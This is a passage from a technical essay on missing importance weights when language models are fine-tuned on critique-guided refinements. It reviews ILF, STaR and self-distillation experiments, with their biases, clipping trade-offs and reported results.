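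The choice of weights also makes no difference when a prompt has only one right output, because every method then puts all the probability on it. This can happen if the model must reply with just a number, but rarely happens when the model writes out its working, since many derivations lead to the same number.

### Prompts that drop out

The bias discussed so far affects the proportions of right answers within a single prompt. There is also a bias across prompts, because a prompt with few accepted refinements contributes little training data and a prompt with none contributes nothing. This second bias can directly lower reward, since the policy gets no examples for the prompts it misses.

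In the code experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 refinements for each of 128 exercises. At least one refinement passed for 61% of the exercises, which gave 78 training examples, one per exercise. The other 50 exercises dropped out. An exercise that the reviser solves 2% of the time has a 55% chance of dropping out after 30 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that refinements passed less often when the critique addressed more bugs, so the exercises that dropped out were probably those whose drafts had several bugs. Easy exercises were also excluded, because the experiments used only exercises on which all 30 of the policy's own attempts had failed. This removed about two thirds of MBPP.

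Importance weights on outputs cannot correct for prompts that have no accepted refinements, because those prompts have no outputs to weight. Keeping one refinement per prompt at least prevents easy prompts from dominating the other prompts that remain. If one exercise has 27 accepted refinements and another has 3, keeping them all gives the easier one nine times as much influence.

In reinforcement learning, a related choice is whether to divide each prompt's update by its number of right answers. Davis and Recht show that this division changes the objective from the average success rate to approximately the average logarithm of the success rate. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard prompt then counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easy one. *ANCORA* (2026) uses this normalisation and notes that a single success in eight attempts gets eight times its usual weight. Davis and Recht see no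 reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain average. In training on refinements, the same division would give more weight to prompts that are hard for the reviser, which may not be the ones that are hard for the policy.

Work on mathematics shows how large the bias can be without critiques. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a synthetic training set built by sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones, and found that the share of problems at the hardest level was 51.1% lower than in the original problem set. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses the imbalance by giving harder problems more attempts, for example 2, 10 and 100 at three levels of difficulty. Critiques can also help. Chen and colleagues gave their reviser only exercises on which the policy had failed all 30 attempts, so without critiques these exercises would have supplied no examples.

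In the summarisation experiments, no posts drop out in this way, because the best of each post's five refinements enters the training set regardless of quality. A post with five poor refinements therefore contributes a poor example.

### What happens over several rounds?

In ILF, developers can repeat the process with the newly trained policy. In the four-output example, the result depends on how the reviser changes. If a separate model writes the refinements and keeps revising in the same way, each round again gives 0.22, 0.11 and 0.67.

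If the policy revises its own drafts, the increased probability of D carries over into the next set of refinements. In the first round, the critique made D 60 times as probable as it was under the policy, B two thirds as probable and C slightly more probable. If it changes the relative odds by the same factors each time, D's share rises from 67% after the first round to 99.3% after the second and 99.99% after the third. The extra rounds don't increase the reward, because the policy was already always right after the first. With correct weights for either target, further rounds would leave the proportions unchanged.

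Chen and colleagues revise only drafts that fail, which would prevent this collapse because a policy that is always right produces no failing drafts. The narrowing could still continue on prompts where the policy makes some errors. Filtering the policy's own first answers causes no such drift on average, but rare outputs can vanish by chance. A sample of 100 first answers contains no D 37% of the time, and a policy fitted closely to that sample would seldom write D again.

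Scheurer and colleagues trained summarisation models in up to three successive rounds, with 100 refinements in each. Human judges compared these models with models trained from scratch on the same number of first-round refinements. They preferred the summaries from repeated rounds 49.4% of the time after two rounds and 50.9% after three, with a standard error of 1.9 points. When Scheurer and colleagues instead trained a fresh model on the pooled refinements from all three rounds, its win rate was 55.6%, although pooling two rounds gave only 48.9%. They suspect that a model trained on one round after another forgets what it learned earlier. Win rates don't measure variety, so the models may also have narrowed like the policy in the example, which loses nearly all its variety without giving any worse answers.

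## How well has training on unweighted refinements worked?

In the two ILF experiments of 2023, unweighted training on refinements gave a summarisation model a small lead over the alternatives and raised a code model's success rate by ten percentage points. The models are old, and by 2026 researchers were using the approach as a baseline for newer methods. The two papers include enough additional measurements to show where the gains came from.

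### Summaries of Reddit posts

Before collecting critiques on a large scale, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models could follow them. They gave GPT-3 models of several sizes a sentence with up to ten offensive words, and told them to remove up to three particular words and change nothing else. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, returned exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and 1.7% for the one with 1 billion. The summarisation experiments therefore used only the largest models.

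For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, annotators critiqued FeedME's draft summary and wrote an ideal summary. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on the drafts, the refinements and the human summaries. Human judges ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts alongside a human-written reference summary of each post. A model's win rate is the share of posts on which its summary beat the reference, with ties counting half.

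Training on 5,000 examples gave win rates of 31.3% with refinements, 28.9% with human summaries and 27.3% with drafts. FeedME without further training reached 22.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 2.4-point lead of refinements over human summaries could easily be chance, because its standard error is also 2.4 points if the errors are independent. In a second round of judging, different people ranked the same summaries alongside some new competitors, and the lead was only 0.6 points (36.0% against 35.4%).

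The lead over FeedME is clearer, but more than half of it did not come from critiques. GPT-3 trained on FeedME's unrevised drafts beat FeedME by 4.8 points, and revision and selection added another 4.0 points. With only 100 examples, revision and selection added nothing, since training on refinements and training on drafts both gave 19.6%, which is below FeedME's score.

Annotators spent an average of 183 seconds on a critique and 196 seconds on a summary, so using critiques to match human summaries saved little of their time.

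### How much did the critiques contribute?

Scheurer and colleagues also had judges compare the refinements themselves with the drafts. When FeedME received only an instruction to improve its draft, judges preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. Adding the critique raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1%. Relative to an even split of 50%, about half of the improvement came from asking for a revision, a quarter from the critique and a quarter from selection.

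How much of the improvement comes from the critique depends on how people write critiques. In the group's 2022 experiment, the researchers wrote the critiques and said how to improve each summary. Revision without a critique brought no improvement (50.3%), while revision with one reached 60.5%. In 2023, the 31 annotators could write whatever they liked, and many of their critiques probably gave the reviser less useful information.

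Even the selected refinements often failed to address the most important point in the critique. Crowd workers found that 57.4% of them addressed it, compared with 49.6% of refinements picked at random. Revisions written without the critique addressed it 30.8% of the time, presumably because some faults are obvious. Summaries that people wrote from scratch, also without the critique, addressed it 74.0% of the time.

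Critiques improved the training texts a little, but nobody fine-tuned a model on the revisions written without critiques, so we don't know how much of this improvement carried over to the trained policy. A model trained on those revisions might have done nearly as well.

### A reward that loses to counting tokens

The score that stands in for the reward in the derivation was a worse guide to quality than length. Refinements chosen by the score beat randomly chosen ones in 56% of comparisons, against 65% for refinements chosen by length. The score averages the model's probability of answering "Yes" over five wordings of the question. The individual wordings ranged from 50.0%, no better than chance, to 58.0%. Embedding similarity, which had worked in 2022, reached only 48.3% on the new critiques.

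Scheurer and colleagues also trained two reward models on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries. These won 63.3% and 61.8% of the time, so they did no better than length either.

Length works well here because a longer refinement is more likely to contain whatever the draft was missing. About 77% of the critiques were about coverage, meaning that the draft left out something important. The drafts averaged 29 tokens and the human summaries 41, with a limit of 48.

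This limits what importance weights could have achieved in the experiment. With this R, the factor exp(βR) would have favoured refinements that were only slightly better than the rest, and dividing by the correct q would not have fixed that. Using length as the reward would have improved the choice among the five refinements, but only because the reviser had already produced five sensible candidates. As β grows, the corresponding quality-only target concentrates on the longest permitted texts, whatever they contain.

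It also does not show what the trained policy learned. If the refinements were longer than the drafts, part of the four-point gain may come from the policy writing longer summaries. The judges' rankings do not separate the effect of length from other improvements.

### Easy to learn, but a larger change

Scheurer and colleagues measured GPT-3's loss on each set of training texts before fine-tuning, and how much fine-tuning changed the model. A lower loss means the original model assigned the texts a higher probability.

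| Training texts | Loss per token before training | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 27.3% |
| Refinements | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 31.3% |
| Human summaries | 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 28.9% |

The small per-token difference in loss between refinements and human summaries adds up to 9.6 over 40 tokens, so a text of that length with the refinements' average loss is about 15,000 times as probable as one with the human summaries' average loss. Judges preferred human summaries to drafts 83.2% of the time and refinements to drafts 69.1% of the time, yet the human summaries were not a better training set. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-3 can approximate the distribution of refinements more closely. In support, they report that the model trained on refinements had a lower loss on new refinements than the model trained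 on human summaries had on new human summaries.

Training on refinements nevertheless changed the model most, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. (Human summaries rank second in the paper's text but last in its table.) Refinements may have had the largest effect because one model wrote them all. If 5,000 examples share the same habits, they push the parameters in a similar direction, while the differences between 31 human writers partly cancel out. The drafts also came from a single model, and they too changed GPT-3 more than the human summaries did. This explanation would fit the prediction that unweighted training teaches the reviser's habits, but Scheurer and colleagues did not test it. Their measurement used texts generated without a prompt, so it also may not carry over to the model's summaries.

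The loss also gives the factor π(x1|c) in the policy-anchored weight, but the table does not include q. An average loss cannot show how unequal the weights are, because that depends on how π/q varies across refinements.

### Selection after training and repeated rounds

Scheurer and colleagues got their best summaries by adding a second selection step at inference time. They sampled 64 summaries from the policy trained on refinements and used one of their reward models to select the best. The win rate rose from 36.0% to 50.8%, level with the human references. The same procedure gave FeedME a win rate of 45.1%. So the trained policy could write summaries as good as the references, but it usually wrote worse ones. Choosing the best of 64 shifts the output towards high reward after training, much as a factor of exp(βR) would during training. It does not correct for q, and it requires generating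 64 summaries for every one that a user sees.

Training the model to critique a draft and then refine it was less successful, with a win rate of 26.1%. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the harder task and say that a larger dataset or better settings might help.

In the experiment with several rounds, a second round helped in one comparison but not in another. A model trained on 100 refinements, then on 100 refinements of its own new drafts, beat a model that had instead continued with 100 more first-round refinements 53.2% of the time, with a standard error of 1.9 points. It had no advantage over a model trained on 200 first-round refinements in one go. FeedME wrote the second-round refinements because the fine-tuned GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and could not revise its own drafts. The experiment therefore could not show whether a self-revising policy narrows over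 time.

### Programs that pass the tests

The code experiments give a cleaner comparison, since unit tests are a much better reward than the summary score. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on programs from several sources, all for the same set of exercises, and tested each version on 100 other MBPP exercises. In the journal version, they added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as revisers. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes all its tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

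| Programs used for fine-tuning | Critiques by | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | – | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' repairs | humans | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements by fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono | humans | 36% | 68% |
| Refinements by GPT-3.5 Turbo | humans | 34% | 68% |
| Refinements by GPT-4 | humans | 32% | 65% |
| Refinements by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | InstructGPT | 19% | 55% |
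| Refinements by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

Training on 78 refinements raised pass@1 from 26% to 36%. The journal version's abstract gives the improvement as 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score of a model after training on MBPP's own solutions, which had made it worse. The tuning did not favour refinements, because Chen and colleagues searched for good training settings for each of the other datasets but reused the settings found for MBPP's solutions when they trained on refinements.

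The differences between revisers are too small to rank them. With 100 test exercises, a pass@1 of about 35% has a standard error of up to 4.8 points, although comparisons are somewhat more precise because every model was tested on the same exercises. The refinements and the annotators' repairs also took different amounts of human work, since the fine-tuned reviser had been trained on another 44 human critiques and repairs before it wrote any training data. The table shows no visible advantage from using GPT-4, a far stronger reviser.

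The 14-point gap in pass@1 between training on MBPP's solutions and training on the refinements is the best evidence in either paper that it matters which of several correct outputs a model trains on. Both sets contain correct programs for the same exercises, so the quality-only target does not distinguish between them. Yet training on the refinements improved the policy's pass@1, while training on MBPP's solutions apparently lowered it.

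Chen and colleagues suspected that MBPP's solutions were unfamiliar to CodeGen-Mono, so they compared the perplexity of the three sets of human- and model-written programs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so at a value of 100 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 100 equally likely options. The three distributions looked similar overall, but MBPP's solutions included more programs with a perplexity of at least 100. A 50-token program with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the policy, while a program of the same length with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴.

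Policy-anchored weights would push in this direction, since they contain π(x1|c) as a factor. But likelihood is only one difference between the two sets. Refinements also repair bugs that CodeGen-Mono itself made, which Chen and colleagues name as a second advantage. They did not compare likely and unlikely programs from the same source, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations.

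The pass@10 figures give a rough check on whether training narrowed the policy's outputs. A policy that had collapsed onto one approach per exercise would gain little from ten attempts instead of one. After training on refinements, ten attempts still raised the success rate by 32 points, compared with 33 before training. These figures show no sign of collapse, but pass@10 measures only whether any attempt passed, so it would not detect a policy that always passes in the same way.

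### Did the reviser use the critique?

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Chen and colleagues shuffled them so that each faulty program came with a critique of a different program. They used CodeGen-Mono without fine-tuning and put one worked example in the prompt. With the right critique, 2.0% of the model's repairs passed, compared with 0.4% with an unrelated one. With ten attempts, the figures were 13.8% and 4.0%. The right critique therefore made a large relative difference, although the model still rarely repaired a program.

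Fine-tuning on 44 human repairs raised the reviser's pass@1 from 2% to 19%. Chen and colleagues ran the shuffling test before this fine-tuning, so the test does not show how much the fine-tuned reviser, which wrote the training data, depended on the critiques.

Critiques by InstructGPT, here a version of GPT-3.5, were much less informative than human critiques. In samples of 50, they addressed 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for human critiques. Some praised the faulty code, and 8% were irrelevant. InstructGPT's refinements were still often correct, so it could fix programs without a useful critique. But training on these refinements left the policy at 19% or 25%, no better than before. Using as many as 200 exercises helped a little but did not close the gap to human critiques. Since InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the refinements, either could be at fault based on these results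 alone. The critiques were probably at fault, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, another model of the GPT-3.5 family, used human critiques to produce refinements that brought the policy to 34%.

### Hints and principles instead of human critiques

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the correct answer in place of a critique to train GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to reason in writing before it answered. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and they kept the rationales that led to the right answer. When the model was wrong, they showed it the right answer as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then deleted the hint and fine-tuned the model as if it had written the rationale without help.

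The hint adds examples for questions that would otherwise drop out of the training set. Adding hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A hint can also produce a rationale that justifies the known answer without showing how to find it, and filtering on the final answer does not remove such rationales.

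Zelikman and colleagues describe the model with the hint as a proposal distribution, which makes their training an off-policy estimate of the average reward. They did not apply the weights that such an estimate requires, and they left the question of when and why hints help for future work. The weight would have been easier to compute than in ILF, because with the question and answer fixed there are no unseen drafts or critiques to sum over, and the probabilities with and without the hint both come from the same model. But they decoded greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so their rationales were not random samples from the proposal.

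The first stage of *Constitutional AI* also trains on unweighted revisions, which a model writes after criticising its own answers. Compared with revising without a critique, this made the revisions of smaller models less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Critiques made a similarly modest contribution to the Reddit summaries. Reinforcement learning followed this stage, so the finished assistant's performance is only weak evidence of how well the stage worked by itself.

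### Why none of these studies isolates the missing weights

Measuring the effect of the weights would require training two policies on the same refinements, one with equal weights and one with the correct weights. These studies all compare policies trained on different texts instead. Refinements differ from human summaries in their author, quality, length and probability under the policy, and any of these could explain a difference in win rate. In STaR, removing the hints removes both the bias they introduce and the examples for the hardest questions.

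Correcting the ILF datasets later with importance weights would also require the discarded refinements, because both datasets contain only one refinement per prompt. When weights are normalised within a prompt, a single example always has a weight of one, whatever the target. Weights could change the training only if the data included several refinements per prompt, or if the weights determined which refinement to keep.

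Finally, the summarisation tests could have detected only a large effect of the weights. The standard error on the difference between two win rates was about 2.4 points, so the weights would have had to change the win rate by nearly five points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. The difference between training on refinements and training on unrevised drafts was only four points.

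## Can the missing weights be put back?

Developers can compute a correct weight for each refinement if the reviser is a model whose token probabilities they can read. But for texts of ordinary length, these weights vary so much that nearly all refinements have almost no effect on training. Researchers have therefore clipped the weights, replaced them with ones that vary less, or left them out. In the most direct comparison so far, leaving them out worked best.

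### One draft and one critique are enough

The probability q(x1|c) sums over every draft and critique that could have led to x1, so nobody can calculate it. But each refinement comes from one recorded draft and one recorded critique, and a single pass through the reviser gives its probability for that particular history, π(x1|c,x0,f). Song and colleagues use this as the denominator:

w = π(x1|c) / π(x1|c,x0,f)

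For any fixed draft and critique,

Σ π(x1|c,x0,f) w R(x1,c) ∇log π(x1|c) = Σ π(x1|c) R(x1,c) ∇log π(x1|c)

The right-hand side is the policy gradient, and neither the draft x0 nor the critique f appears in it. Averaging over drafts and critiques therefore leaves it unchanged, so we don't need to know how likely an annotator was to write a particular critique.

The same denominator works for fine-tuning towards either target. In fine-tuning, the policy-anchored weight contains the policy from before training, while the weight in the policy gradient contains the current policy.

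Averaging the conditional weight over all histories that end in the same x1 gives the marginal weight π(x1|c)/q(x1|c), so conditional weights are a noisier version of the weights that ILF leaves out. To use them, developers also have to store the reviser's token probabilities, which do not exist for repairs written by people, and count rejected refinements as zeros instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues kept one passing refinement per exercise. With conditional weights, this would give an exercise that the reviser solves 10% of the time about ten times its proper influence.

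### When a critique steers away from a right answer

With conditional weights, the support condition must hold after each critique, so the reviser must still be able to produce every right answer that the policy can produce. Marginal weights would only require that each of these answers be possible after at least one critique. Language models give nearly every token a positive probability, so the condition usually holds formally, but it fails if the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

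In a finite sample, a very small probability is almost as bad as zero. In the four-output example, the policy writes the right answer B 30% of the time. If a critique recommends D's approach so strongly that the reviser writes B only once in 10,000 refinements, B's weight is 3,000. In 99% of batches of 100 refinements, B does not appear, and the estimate omits the output that accounts for three quarters of the policy gradient. In the other 1%, B's contribution is at least 100 times too large. The estimates average to the correct value over all batches, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

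Even a perfect estimate would only equal the policy gradient, which developers can also estimate from the policy's own answers without critiques. If an output is likely only with the critique, its weight has a small numerator and a large denominator, so weighting almost removes it from the training data.

Weighted refinements would still be useful if they gave the same gradient with less noise. The ideal reviser would repair the policy's failures but produce the various right answers in the same proportions as the policy does. If the policy is right 1% of the time, every refinement by such a reviser would have a weight of 0.01 and contribute equally, while 99 of 100 first answers would contribute nothing. Real critiques seldom preserve these proportions, because they point to a particular repair.

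### How many refinements equal one sample?

If the weights average one, the effective sample size of n refinements is about n/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight. In the four-output example, the policy-anchored weights of the 90 accepted refinements have an average square of 3.0, so the effective sample size is about 30. For the quality-only target, it is 54.

These outputs are single items, but a text's weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose that at each position the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the reviser prefers one of them 65 to 35. Each token multiplies the weight's second moment by 1.1. After 100 tokens the second moment is about 14,000, so it takes about 14,000 refinements to match one sample from the policy.

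The second moment gives a larger estimate of the required sample size because it includes extremely rare weights that most samples never contain. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the required size grows as the exponential of the KL divergence. The divergence here is 0.047 per token, which gives about 110 refinements for 100 tokens. The number still grows exponentially with length, reaching around 10²⁰ at 1,000 tokens.

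Song and colleagues measured the ratios on AIME24, the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 142 per text and 0.129 per token, which implies texts of about 1,100 tokens. A typical refinement was therefore about 10⁶² times more probable given the draft and critique than without them, so its weight would be about 10⁻⁶². The standard deviation per token was 0.55. If the log-ratios followed a normal distribution, each token would multiply the second moment by about 1.4, far more than in the invented case. Song and colleagues conclude that weighting whole texts is infeasible.

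### What clipping buys

Clipping limits each weight to a range around one, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In the four-output example, the ratios π/q for B, C and D are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.017, and clipping turns them into 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. This removes most of the noise, since the 90 accepted refinements are then equivalent to 87 equally weighted samples instead of 30. But most of the bias remains, because D still makes up 59% of the weighted data, compared with 67% without weights and 2.5% under the policy-anchored target.

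A wider clipping range moves the result closer to the target but brings back the noise. The trade-off is worse on long texts, because almost every whole-text weight is far outside any reasonable range. Clipping would then give nearly all refinements the lower limit as their weight, which is the same as using equal weights with a smaller learning rate.

In practice, developers weight and clip each token separately, multiplying its update by its own ratio instead of the product of all the ratios. Song and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation that replaces the product with one plus the sum of the log-ratios. The approximation works when the sum is close to zero. On AIME24 the sum is about −142, so the approximation gives about −141 for a weight that is practically zero. Token-level weights on long texts are therefore biased even before clipping.

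### Training on refinements with rewards

Song and colleagues test these options in a reinforcement learning method that uses text feedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes a draft, a much larger model (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507) writes a critique of under 200 words, and Llama revises the draft. The revision prompt asks for a fresh solution that mentions neither the draft nor the critique. This probably helps keep the revision plausible as a first answer, since Llama would almost never write a phrase such as "as the critique points out" without seeing a critique.

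Their self-distillation method trains the policy on the refinement x1, using the average of w A ∇log π(x1|c) as the gradient. Here w is the importance weight and A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline. They consider the full weight, a clipped weight and w = 1, and choose w = 1.

A baseline reduces noise by comparing each reward with the expected reward. Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline. This method fails for refinements when the critiques work well. If all eight refinements in a group are right, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing even though its drafts were wrong. This happens in 66% of groups of eight when refinements are right 95% of the time, and in 92% of groups when they are right 99% of the time.

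Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the drafts. If 40% of the drafts are right, a right refinement has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one has −0.4. The refinements stay informative until the policy itself is reliable. They also considered subtracting only the reward of the refinement's own draft, but this is usually noisier and gives no update when the draft and the refinement are both right.

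They prove that subtracting the drafts' average leaves the gradient unbiased if the full weights are used. Without the weights, the proof no longer applies, and the baseline changes what the policy learns. As the policy improves, the advantage of a correct refinement shrinks to zero, so the policy can stop changing before it matches the reviser's proportions, whereas fine-tuning on refinements continues until it does.

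The baseline also gives wrong refinements a negative advantage, which lowers their probability. The correct weight reduces this effect as the policy becomes less likely to produce them, but w = 1 does not, and the objective can grow without limit as their probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that ordinary filtered fine-tuning is stable because it has no such negative examples.

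### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

Song and colleagues compare the method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the group average as its baseline. The single-turn version rewards only first answers, and the multi-turn version also rewards revisions. They also test Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the model. Their second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique. The table gives the quality of first answers after training, as a percentage for puzzles and mathematics and as a score from 1 to 10 for writing. Training sets are in brackets.

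| Task | Untrained | GRPO, single-turn | GRPO, multi-turn | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
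| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

On two of the three puzzles, self-distillation more than doubles the success rate of either version of GRPO. Each puzzle test has 200 problems, so chance cannot explain gaps of over 40 points. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the differences there are too small to mean much.

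Multi-turn GRPO shows why the training of first answers has to include the refinements. It taught the model to use critiques but not to answer well without them. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, it raised accuracy after a critique to 63.6% but left first-answer accuracy at 35.2%.

The content of the critiques mattered too. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both tasks they tried. In Shortest Path, where the model must find a path through a grid, ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck answering "infeasible" to every problem. A critique could name a valid move the draft had missed.

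### Is the bias really mild?

Song and colleagues compared versions of self-distillation on MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. Both forms of clipped weights made training unstable and gave lower accuracy than equal weights. The researchers conclude that the noise from the weights does more harm than the bias from leaving them out, and call the bias mild and benign.

The experiment shows only that clipped token-level weights, which are themselves biased, do worse than no weights. The paper's discussion also mentions full weights, but the reported comparison doesn't include them, so it doesn't measure how much harm comes from leaving out the full correction.

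They also tested the method closest to ILF. It imitates correct refinements, ignores incorrect ones, and uses equal weights, but it did worse than a baseline and the other two versions with equal weights. Equal weights alone therefore do not explain the good results.

Several features of the algorithm may also have kept the bias small. Alongside the refinements, it runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own first answers, which rewards right answers in whatever form the policy writes them. The listed coefficient for this part is 0.1, and in the mathematics runs it starts at zero, so its influence may be modest. None of the reported ablations removes this part, and ILF doesn't have it. The algorithm also uses the drafts' average reward as a baseline, which reduces the influence of the refinements as the policy improves. In most runs, the interaction ends when the draft is right,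 so prompts the policy has mastered produce few refinements.

The puzzle tests show the largest gains, but they are also the least likely to reveal the bias because they come from the same generator as the training problems. The reviser's habits are more likely to cause errors on new kinds of prompts.

The gains are smaller when the test differs from the training data. On MATH500, self-distillation beats the better version of GRPO by only two points. On the story test, it beats GRPO by 2.0 points out of 10, but the lead is 0.4 on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing that were absent from training. Song and colleagues link the size of the gains to how closely the training and test data match.

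One would expect this if the refinements taught the model habits that transfer poorly, but other explanations also fit. Competition mathematics may be too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, and most methods generalise less well to unfamiliar data. Separating these explanations would require a run with less bias on the same prompts, and clipping the weights did not produce one.

### Predicting the critique instead

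Feedback modelling avoids the problem of missing weights. The policy still trains with multi-turn reinforcement learning, but it also learns to predict the critique from the prompt and the draft. The critic's texts are exact samples from the distribution the policy is learning to predict, so this extra task needs no importance weights. The policy never has to imitate a refinement as its first answer.

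Why predicting critiques should improve answers is less obvious. Song and colleagues argue that rewards carry little information when success is rare. They show that if a fraction ε of answers is correct, finding even the sign of one gradient component takes on the order of 1/ε answers. For the untrained model on Binary Matrix, that would be about 1,000 answers. Every failed draft, however, still receives a critique describing what went wrong.

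Their analysis shows that predicting critiques can change the model's internal representations in directions that a rare reward hardly affects, but it does not prove that these changes raise the reward. In the experiments, feedback modelling did better than self-distillation on all three puzzles and both MATH500 comparisons, but not on either writing test. So on most tasks, a method that does not use refinements as first answers did at least as well as training on them with equal weights.

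A model trained this way can also critique its own drafts when it is in use. Song and colleagues let it revise for up to five rounds and found that the improvement levelled off after a few.

### A weight that stays close to one

*Skill-SD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weights when training agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. After each attempt, another model writes a short summary of what worked, what failed and how to proceed next time. The policy acts without this summary, while the teacher is a copy of the policy with the summary in its prompt. In the main version, the policy writes the text and the teacher only assigns probabilities to the policy's tokens.

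The weight in this version is the current policy's probability for a token divided by that of the slightly older policy that generated it. Because Wang and colleagues go through each batch only once, the ratio stays close to one. They correct for a small lag in training and avoid the large gap between a model with extra information and one without.

The weight still matters when its value is exactly one, because it changes the gradient. For each token, let ℓ be its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the teacher. The loss uses

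k = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The average of k over the policy's tokens equals the reverse KL divergence. But the policy also determines which tokens appear in that average, and differentiating k alone ignores this. The result is, on average, the gradient of the forward KL divergence, so the policy would minimise that instead. Multiplying k by the weight before differentiating adds the missing part, and Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the gradient of the reverse KL divergence at each token.

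How much the weight matters in practice is unclear, because none of the reported runs removes it. The runs also multiply the whole distillation loss by 0.001 before adding it to the GRPO loss, so rewards provide most of the training signal.

One ablation by Wang and colleagues is closer to training on refinements. The teacher writes the text with the summary in view, and each token's weight is π(token|c) divided by the teacher's probability. Training went well at first but collapsed partway through on both benchmarks, whether or not the teacher was updated along with the policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to increasingly unstable ratios. They report an accuracy of 45.6% on AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, and 12.5% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 64.9% and 62.5% for the main version.

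The tests were small, with 57 tasks and 64 puzzles, so the main version's 14-point lead over plain GRPO on AppWorld amounts to only eight tasks. A collapse on both benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance. But without a run on teacher-written text with equal weights, we cannot tell how much of the collapse came from the weights and how much from the unfamiliar text.

### Weights without the right denominator

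For most fine-tuning data, nobody knows how likely the writer was to produce each text. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and Can Be Improved)*, still add importance weights to fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes their weight as the current policy's probability divided by a reference model's, with clipping values of 0.2 and 1.8.

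The weights are meant to tighten the lower bound that connects fine-tuning with the success rate. Let π̄ be a fixed copy of the current policy. With exact weights,

probability of a right answer ≥ Σ q(x1|c) R(x1,c) [π̄(x1|c)/q(x1|c)] [1 + log(π(x1|c)/π̄(x1|c))]

The two sides are equal when π = π̄. In the four-output example, the untrained policy is right 40% of the time, and the weighted bound is also 0.40, while the unweighted bound is −1.49. However, the weights must have q as their denominator, and the improvement is not guaranteed if the reference model's probabilities differ from those of the actual source or if clipping changes the weights. For refinements, developers could use π(x1|c,x0,f) as the denominator, but they would again face the noise on long texts.

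The independent results are mixed. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training with these weights was about as stable as with the paper's own method but ended with lower performance. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.1% on MATH500 when trained with the weights and 8.7% with plain fine-tuning. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing rival methods, and neither uses critiques.

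DFT, the rival method in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weights each token by its probability under the policy, with no denominator. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar weight by different reasoning. Their method, LUFFY, uses GRPO with groups of eight solutions, seven by the policy and one by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The correct weight would divide the policy's probability by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to one because the two models split text into tokens differently and because doing so lets them use existing datasets.

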